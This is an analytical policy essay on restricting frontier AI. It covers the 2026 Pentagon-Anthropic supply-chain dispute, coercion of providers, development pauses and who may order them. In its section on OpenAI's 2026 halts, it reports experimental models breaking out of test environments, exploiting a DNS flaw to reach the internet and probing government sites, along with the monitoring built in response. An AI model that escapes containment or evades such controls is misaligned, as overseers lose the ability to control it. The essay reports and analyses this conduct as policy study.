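### The "supply chain risk" dispute

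Officials can also pressure providers without imposing a legal duty, through threats, public accusations or private requests. In the best-documented case of 2026, officials threatened a provider's business to get it to loosen its limits.

The Defense Department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to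 stop using Anthropic's technology.

Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He made the formal determination on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department then ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

The department argues that armed forces can't depend on a supplier that can veto lawful operations. Its spokesman denied any interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that a vendor's control over military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable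 enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department relied on two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had violated the procurement law it cited. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and that Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security.

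On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 supply-chain law. The law covers actions that "manipulate" a system to "deny" or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read these words as requiring no hostile motive, so an openly stated restriction can qualify. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this turns a defence against foreign sabotage into a way to coerce suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive acts, not what she called "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

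The rulings can coexist because they concern separate designations, and Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to rehear it.

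The department was entitled to stop buying Claude, as even Lin accepted, and choosing another supplier would have met its stated need. The ban covering contractors' unrelated business is much harder to defend, because a contractor's use of Claude for payroll has no effect on whether a weapon works. The September ruling also matters for safety, because terms of use and graded access are often the milder alternative to a shutdown, and providers may hesitate to keep them if openly enforcing a limit can get a company treated as a security risk.

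### Persuasion and coercion

American courts have long distinguished between officials who try to persuade a company and officials who threaten it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for the young. It thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done about the lists. The commission could not ban books, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people don't lightly ignore a veiled threat of prosecution.

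In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. An official may criticise a group and urge companies to avoid it, but may not use regulatory power over those companies to punish the group's speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges look at the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. In 2025 an appeals court nevertheless held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

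Customers have even less protection. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users who blamed government pressure for the removal of posts lacked standing to sue, because they hadn't shown that officials were likely to cause further removals. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate. A customer who loses access to an AI model would have a similar problem if the provider called the cutoff a business decision.

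These cases also protect speech, which limits their use for AI. Lin could rely on the First Amendment because the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. If officials ask a provider to withhold working attack code because criminals might use it, a court might find that the request doesn't affect protected speech. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, officials clearly had power over the company. But the wording of the request isn't public, and OpenAI complied instead of suing, so no court has considered whether the request was coercive.

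### When pressure can be justified

An official who learns that a cloud customer is preparing an attack should call the provider immediately and ask it to act, rather than wait for a rule. A request can also keep a vulnerability secret, and a provider that knows the facts better than the official can suggest a narrower measure or refuse.

The last advantage exists only if the company can safely refuse. A request is defensible when officials could lawfully have ordered the same thing and don't threaten the company over something unrelated, such as its other contracts. Officials should also put the request in writing within a few days, give reasons to an independent reviewer, and either replace it with a formal order or let it lapse, because the company has no rule to appeal against. Hegseth's ultimatum fails this test because he threatened Anthropic's business with companies and agencies that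 had no part in the dispute.

### Costs to compliant customers

Identity checks create records of honest customers, which thieves may steal and officials may use for other purposes. A start-up may not want a cloud company to know who funds it, especially if that company sells a competing product. Exempting small rentals of computing power would avoid most of this harm and lose little, since small-scale work is nearly impossible to police.

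Wrongful cut-offs do more damage. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that the European Union had just sanctioned. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days. A small company without lawyers might have waited much longer.

Providers tend to be too strict because they are penalized for serving a banned customer but not for dropping an innocent one. In a hypothetical example, a provider earns $200,000 a year from each customer and would face a $50 million penalty if one turned out to be a banned company. It saves money by dropping any customer with more than a 0.4% chance of being banned. At that threshold, 249 of every 250 customers it drops are innocent. A law can correct this by protecting providers that have made an honest check and by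 requiring them to give customers notice, reasons, a quick appeal and time to copy their files. An immediate cut-off should require evidence of imminent harm.

Errors do more harm when customers depend on a few companies. If the largest providers share a blacklist, a wrongly listed business may have no other provider to use. Expensive duties also favour the largest providers, much as licensing costs favour the largest developers.

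### Reporting on a rival

A cloud company may have to report on a model maker that is both its customer and its competitor. Amazon, which warned about Fable 5 in June, is an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, but also competes with it by developing its own models. Google likewise sells computing power to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it through Gemini. Such a provider might exaggerate the danger of a rival's model, or not report a danger because the model's maker spends billions of dollars with it.

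Routine reports are safest when they contain only details that the law specifies, such as the number of chips, the hours used and who owns the customer, because these are hard to slant. The cloud company should report the same details for its own models and keep customers' data away from the staff who develop those models. A warning about a dangerous ability involves judgement, so the provider should disclose its interests, and officials should have CAISI reproduce the finding before they act on a competitor's claim.

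## Temporary pauses in development

A pause gives people time to learn or fix something before they continue, while most other restrictions on frontier AI change who may build or use it, and on what terms. At an OpenAI staff meeting in September 2026, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Two months later, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the same essay, he revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is consistent with his view because postponing one training run is very different from stopping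 a whole field.

### What stops, and who stops

| What stops | What can continue | What the pause guards against | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Training, testing and internal use | Misuse by customers | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September |
| Internal use | Training and testing | Harm from a model with wide access to the company's own code and computers | Anthropic will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days |
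| Testing | Training and the use of existing models | Break-outs from test environments | OpenAI's September halt covered evaluations as well as training |
| Training | The use of existing models | New abilities that nobody can yet contain | OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August |

OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Holding back a release protects customers and the people those customers might attack, but it can't prevent a model from escaping during training. A halt to testing makes sense while engineers repair an insecure test environment. If the halt lasts much longer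 than the repair, it prevents them from gathering the evidence that would justify resuming tests.

A company that pauses stops only its own work. A government can stop every developer in its country, but not those abroad. Several governments acting together could cover most of the frontier, but each would want proof that the others had stopped.

Unlike a pause, a ban has no planned end. A speed limit lets work continue but spaces it out, as the SAFE AI bill's limits on capability growth would. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, and Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's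 *People must remain in control of the future* instead argues for a ceiling on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a developer that reached the ceiling would have to stay there.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improvement takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Either delay could be useful or useless, depending on what people learn during it.

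### When waiting pays

Suppose a developer has built a system that is probably safe but might cause a disaster. The system has a chance *p* of being unsafe, in which case launching it would cause a loss *L*. A pause would cause a loss *c* and have a chance *q* of revealing whether the system is safe. On present evidence launching looks worthwhile, so the developer will launch if there is no pause.

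If the pause reveals nothing, the developer launches anyway and has lost *c*. If it reveals that the system is safe, the developer also launches, again having lost *c*. The pause makes a difference only if it reveals that the system is unsafe, which happens with probability *q* × *p*. The developer then holds the system back and avoids the loss *L*. On average:

gain from a pause = *q* × *p* × *L* − *c*

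Suppose a system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe system could cause a loss of $1,000 billion, and a pause would cost $5 billion. If the pause has a 20% chance of settling whether the system is safe, it avoids an expected $10 billion of harm, for a net gain of $5 billion. If that chance is only 5%, the pause avoids an expected $2.5 billion of harm, for a net loss of $2.5 billion. The pause breaks even when the chance of settling the question, *q*, is 10%.

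Now suppose a rival doesn't pause and has a 30% chance of taking the lead, and that its system has an 8% chance of being unsafe instead of 5%. The extra expected harm is 0.3 × 0.03 × $1,000 billion, or $9 billion, which turns the gain of $5 billion into a loss of $4 billion.

| Invented example, in billions of dollars | Harm avoided | Cost of delay | Extra harm from a rival | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
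| 20% chance of an answer | 10 | 5 | 0 | gain of 5 |
| 5% chance of an answer | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | loss of 2.5 |
| 20% chance of an answer, 30% chance that a rival takes the lead | 10 | 5 | 9 | loss of 4 |
| The same, but an agreement cuts the rival's chance to 10% | 10 | 5 | 3 | gain of 2 |

The third row still overstates the pause's value if the rival ignores what the pause reveals. The developer's findings then help only in the 70% of cases where it keeps the lead, so they prevent $7 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, and the loss grows to $7 billion. A developer that pauses therefore has good reason to share what it learns about safety, even with competitors.

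The formula applies only when launching looks worthwhile at the start, which with these figures means that a safe system would bring benefits of more than about $53 billion. Below that, the developer should hold the system back until someone produces evidence that it is safe, and a pause needs no separate argument.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop wilderness. Development is hard to undo, but preserved land can still be developed later. If better information is on its way, preserving the land therefore has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. The expected harm avoided, *q* × *p* × *L*, is a simple version of that value. But Arrow and Fisher's landowner had no rival. An AI developer that waits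 may be unable to regain its lead, so waiting can also be irreversible.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a society that adopts a productive but possibly dangerous technology and learns about the danger over time. The best course is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster as confidence in its safety grows. If the possible damage rises with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This supports releasing an AI model in stages more than stopping work on it, especially when people can learn about its dangers only by using it.

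The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives much more weight to the harm from delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who are already alive, most of whom will die of disease or old age unless medicine improves greatly. In one of his examples, superintelligence would raise a person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it would then be better than never launching it, as long as the risk of catastrophe was below about 97%. His fuller models often favour developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

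The 97% compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, while a pause only postpones the launch. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, a six-month delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or roughly 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting lives alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. So even someone who accepts Bostrom's starting point can support a short pause if people are likely to learn something from it, and anyone who also cares about future generations will accept a longer one.

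### Pauses in biology and the 2023 letter

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and ended the moratorium after seven months. They replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and still ruled out a few. Researchers working under those rules later found less danger than many had feared, and the US government relaxed its version of the rules from the late 1970s.

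The moratorium gave scientists time to agree on how to begin safely, but they learned how dangerous the work was afterwards, by doing it carefully. They had advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, everyone could tell which experiments the letter covered, and hardly anyone was making money from them yet.

The US government imposed a longer halt in October 2014, when it stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The purpose was to weigh the risks and benefits and write a policy for reviewing such work. The National Institutes of Health stopped 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. The halt had no set end date and lasted three years and two months, until officials introduced a system of expert review for new proposals. It did not apply to privately funded research or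 to laboratories abroad. The review system did not settle the argument about the danger, and in May 2025 the government ordered another pause.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The pause was meant to allow time to develop shared safety protocols that outside experts would oversee. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major developer stopped because of the letter. Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter offered competitors no way to check on one another, so each had reason to expect the others to carry on.

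### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI's own models set off its pauses. After the Hugging Face break-in, it first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Then, for two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the purpose as securing its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses, and extending its monitoring.

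The August pause led OpenAI to isolate risky work more strictly from the internet and from other internal networks. It also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

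A research model nevertheless got limited internet access in September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

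The two-week pause in August was therefore too short to close every route to the internet, although OpenAI had said it was still putting the new controls in place. But the pauses did lead to repairs, and a short pause is well suited to finding out whether an agent can get out of a test environment, because engineers can test this directly. The pauses revealed less about why the agents kept looking for ways out.

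The rules for ending the halts were much weaker. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI also promises in its written policy that once a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, the company will stop further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* calls this condition circular because OpenAI had never published the standard. Even if a company committee followed the process perfectly, outsiders would not learn whether the safeguards were adequate.

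The criticism is fair. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra models might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and by 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but nobody outside OpenAI could compare them with a requirement written in advance. OpenAI went some way towards fixing this on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning.

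Anthropic delayed its pretraining run, although no incident had prompted it to. Lotz reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as intended. Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary. Parekh dates the delay from November to January, so its results aren't known yet.

### Rivals, jumps and pauses that never end

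Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same delay would use up about two-thirds of the 64-day lead that closed models had over Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, and a fifth to a third of their lead over open-weight models in hacking. A company that pauses also keeps paying for computers, though it can use idle training chips to serve customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

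A company's lead over less careful rivals protects the public only if the company uses some of that lead for safety work, such as checking its models. Rivals may also slow down when the leader does, if they depend on distilling its models or copying its published methods. Nobody knows how strong this effect is, and it would be small between two American companies that train their own frontier models. Losing the lead is therefore a strong objection to one company stopping for a year, but a much weaker objection to a delay of a few weeks for a repair that the company needs anyway.

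Critics also warn that progress will jump when a pause ends. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for a year, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods. If the largest clusters double in size and training becomes three times as efficient, the first run after the pause could have six times the effective computing power of the last run before it. Safety researchers would then face a larger sudden change than they would have without the pause.

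How far progress jumps after a pause depends on what was paused. A pause on release alone surprises the public most, because the company keeps improving its models privately. A pause that also covers capabilities research and chip purchases leads to a smaller jump, but it costs far more and is harder to verify. Developers can also restart gradually. OpenAI's decision to try smaller runs before its largest one is a good example, because testers have a chance to stop after each run.

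A temporary pause may also become permanent, because officials can expect blame for a disaster that follows a restart but not for an invention that never appeared. The gain-of-function halt gives this worry some support, since it lasted more than three years without a fixed end. Company pauses seem more likely to end too early, because the developer loses customers every week and decides for itself when the problem is solved. Laws that impose pauses therefore need expiry dates, and companies' own pauses need someone outside the company to confirm that the work is finished.

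The strongest objection to a pause is that researchers may learn nothing from it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads tests of alignment methods at Anthropic, said in September that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He also put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If he is right about both, the danger is large, but a six-month pause would probably not remove it. Researchers may also be able to learn some things only by studying more capable models, which no one can build while training is halted.

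Supporters can reply that developers already have more models than they can properly examine. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If building takes three months and checking takes five, unchecked systems accumulate, and a pause lets testers catch up. The same reasoning supports adding testers, since the backlog will otherwise return soon after the pause ends.

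### A pause among countries

A pause covering the whole frontier would have to include the United States and China. President Trump and President Xi agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. Amodei thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. An international pause has little political support at present, though researchers have worked out in some detail what one would require.

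The fullest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and co-authors. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller runs above 10^22. Members would also have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and move it into a monitored data centre. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until development could proceed safely, but it has no end date, so in practice it might be closer to a ban than a pause.

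The threshold of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. It has to be low because, at the rates of improvement Barnett collected, a training run of 10^24 operations could match a model trained today with 10^26 in about one to four years. For the same reason, the agreement also restricts research into better training methods. Barnett expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to need some restrictions on research.

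Each country would have to verify several things about the others:

- where their existing chips are;
- where new chips go when they leave the factory;
- whether the chips in monitored data centres are running forbidden training;
- whether anyone is secretly doing forbidden research.

Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement starts, and that military data centres are a particular problem because a country may refuse to let inspectors in even if it is telling the truth about them. If nobody trusts the monitoring, countries could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm that the chips have no power. That would be convincing, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

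Research is harder to inspect than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures that could help, though Scher says some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. Eight, such as rewards for whistleblowers, target secret projects. Twelve apply to known laboratories, including resident auditors like the inspectors the US has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Five concern how declared chips are used, and three would limit the spread of algorithms and of models that can do AI research.

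Several facts would make the inspectors' job easier. Scher estimates that the relevant researchers number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to interview. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so advancing the frontier eventually requires a cluster large enough to detect. Criminal penalties would also deter investors and most scientists. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10% would mean that the threshold failed after 11 to 42 years instead of one to four. Scher admits that the guess is speculative, and progress may not be proportional to effort.

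Other facts make it easier to cheat on a pause. Much useful research can be done on clusters too small for inspectors to find. Even a strong right of inspection may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but no country has ever done so. AI systems that do research would make cheating easier still, because a secret project would need fewer people who might talk. But close monitoring of software raises fewer objections than close monitoring of people.

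These measures could probably detect a large programme trying to train a frontier model in secret, but would be much less likely to detect a small group improving its algorithms. An agreement could therefore be fairly reliable for a year or two, but less so afterwards unless its members kept lowering the threshold.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to impose a temporary pause in development before they decide whether they want one. He describes 15 ways this could happen and considers five almost impossible to reverse. These are more efficient training, new approaches that need far less computing power, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of models that act on their own.

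Once a company has developed a dangerous model, its government can't prove to rivals that no copy survives, even if the company never released the model and later deleted it, because copying a file leaves no reliable trace. Those rivals would then want to watch every small cluster that could run the model. Barnett's plan assumes that existing models are not that dangerous, and his definition of "dangerous" includes models that can substantially help to build a catastrophic successor. That assumption looks less safe now that Anthropic considers its new models capable enough to need a waiting period before those models help develop later ones.

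Nobody can say in advance when it will be too late to pause, so Barnett recommends acting early to preserve the option. This applies Arrow and Fisher's argument about wilderness to the ability to pause. It justifies preparations that impose little burden, such as tracking new chips and agreeing on inspection methods, while people still disagree about the danger. It doesn't show that governments should pause now, and it gives weaker support to more burdensome preparations such as limits on research.

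### What a justified pause needs

A pause should start with a question that researchers can answer in the time available. "Can agents get out of this test environment?" suits a two-week pause, and "Do our safeguards stop people from using this model to make a biological weapon?" might take two months. "Is superintelligence safe?" is too broad, though researchers may be able to break it into parts they can test.

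During a pause, someone also has to work on the question that prompted it. The 2014 funding halt came with a formal study of risks and benefits, and after the July break-in OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to its new secure environments. An order that denied safety researchers access to frontier models would make an answer less likely and so reduce the value of the pause.

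A pause must cover everyone whose continued work would defeat its purpose. If one company has a leaky test environment, only that company needs to stop. If the danger comes from any model above a certain ability, the pause must cover every developer close to that level, including Chinese ones. In the invented example, the pause is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of taking the lead is below one in six.

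During a pause, outsiders need a way to check that development has stopped. For a single company, evaluators with the same access as employees could inspect its logs. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI has promised to do the same. Checking a pause by countries would require inspectors and records of where chips are.

The authority or company that orders a pause should write the rule for ending it before the pause begins. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which fix in advance the price fall that will stop trading, so that nobody has to choose it in a panic. If the reason for the pause is a leaky test environment, the rule might require an outside team to make 1,000 varied attempts to reach the internet. If every attempt fails, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 attempts of that kind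 would succeed, and training resumes. If one succeeds, engineers repair the fault and the team repeats the test. The rule also needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days. If the deadline passes without an answer, anyone who wants to extend the pause should have to explain what more another 30 days would reveal.

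## Who may impose restrictions and how that power is limited

Suppose the government secretly orders an AI company to withdraw its best model by the evening and gives no reasons. Officials may have caught a foreign group using the model to break into hospitals, or they may be punishing the company because its chief executive criticised the president on television. The order and the error message customers see are the same in both cases. The hospital attacks may justify the order, but officials have still imposed it in the wrong way, because nobody outside can distinguish it from the punishment of a critic.

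Requiring officials to produce the evidence an honest order would rest on can help distinguish restrictions meant to prevent an attack from those meant to punish a critic. Officials who fear an attack can name the ability that worries them, let someone else test for it, and explain why they have not restricted any rival models that have it too. Officials who want to punish a critic will find that last explanation the hardest to give. Almost every model has some real flaw, so finding one in the critic's model proves little about the officials' motive.

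People suspected both motives in 2026. Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order. No published record shows whether spite played a part. There is better evidence from the Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic. In its own records, the department gave the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for calling it a supply chain risk, and Judge Lin relied on those words when she blocked the designation in March, as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* shows.

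Judges can still read such evidence differently. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote in the parallel September case that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. But neither court would have had much to examine without written reasons.

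### Comparing the possible deciders

| Decider | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Best on its own model, weak on outside threats | Seconds to hours | Low, since it earns money from the model | To owners and customers, much less to strangers |
| Executive agency, such as the Commerce Department | Moderate; relies on developers and testers | Hours to days | Separate from the company, but not from the president | To Congress and, in part, to courts |
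| Intelligence service, such as the NSA | Best on adversaries | Hours to days | Limited, since it may want the model for itself | Mostly in secret, to a few officials and committees |
| Court | Whatever the two sides bring | Days for an emergency ruling, months for a full one | High | Published reasons and appeals |
| Legislature | Broad, rarely technical | Months or years | Separate from the agency, but open to lobbying and party loyalty | To voters |
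| International body | Wide, if members share what they know | Usually months | Not tied to one country, but dependent on its members | To governments |

The bodies in the table that can decide fastest are the least independent, which is a good reason to divide the work among several bodies. A legislature can settle in advance which dangers justify a restriction order and who may issue it. An agency can then issue an order that lasts a few days, and a court can decide whether it may last longer. An intelligence service should supply evidence about attackers but leave the decision to others. The NSA, for example, breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

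An international body is too slow for emergencies. The UN's scientific panel published its brief on the OpenAI break-in two months after the company disclosed it, and the panel can only advise. Such a body is better suited to checking whether countries keep an agreement.

### A stop created by contract

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes that companies give an outsider the power to stop them, rather than wait for Congress to act. It notes that the independent evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit would have no power to halt anything. A bank supervisor, by contrast, doesn't depend on the bank for pay, has a known set of escalating measures that runs from asking a question to issuing an order, and can use the strongest of them, for example by freezing a product.

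Under the proposed contract, a supervisor would have a short, published list of things to stop:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability;
- letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment.

A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors. The contract would also need to provide for a fast appeal and a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. Every decision to override the supervisor would have to be published, with the reason and the name of whoever made it.

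There is a precedent in banking. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread. It published what it found and suspended or expelled members that failed. Legislators later took over the task.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a developer facing a stop to years of work can withdraw, restructure itself or move the work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, but concede that this "will not hold the unwilling" and that lasting oversight needs a law. To protect whoever signs first, the stops would take effect only once a set number of developers had joined.

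The banking precedent shows how large this gap is. A bank expelled from the clearing house lost its place in the system banks used to settle payments with one another. A developer that left an AI contract would lose nothing comparable unless its cloud provider also refused to serve it. Even that refusal would matter less to Google and Meta, which own their computers.

A supervisor may also have a power and not use it. Swiss regulators worried about Credit Suisse for years but did not use their strongest powers before it collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that someone record and review decisions not to act. Three of these four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the proposal. The contract is still worth trying among developers that have already promised to admit evaluators, because legislators would then see which rules work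 before writing them into law.

### Statutory authority and notice

An American agency can restrict only what Congress has empowered it to restrict. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts would apply these limits to AI and concludes that no existing agency has the power to approve AI models in general. The Defense Production Act, which presidents sometimes invoke, is meant to secure supplies for defence, and using it to keep a product off the market would invite a lawsuit. Just Security likewise argues that a compulsory permit system would need authority from an existing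 statute or a new one.

A new law would also have to deal with delay. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of the draft can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final text can take another 90. Together these steps can take up to eight months, not counting drafting. Open-weight models have recently caught up with frontier models at hacking within four to seven months, so the rule could arrive after the danger it addresses has spread. Congress can waive the White House reviews, and an agency can skip public comment for military or foreign affairs matters or for "good cause", such as an emergency.

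### Courts and export controls

The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public notice and judicial review, with two narrow exceptions. The president must tell two congressional committees in advance about amendments to the export regulations, but a letter to one company arguably doesn't amend them.

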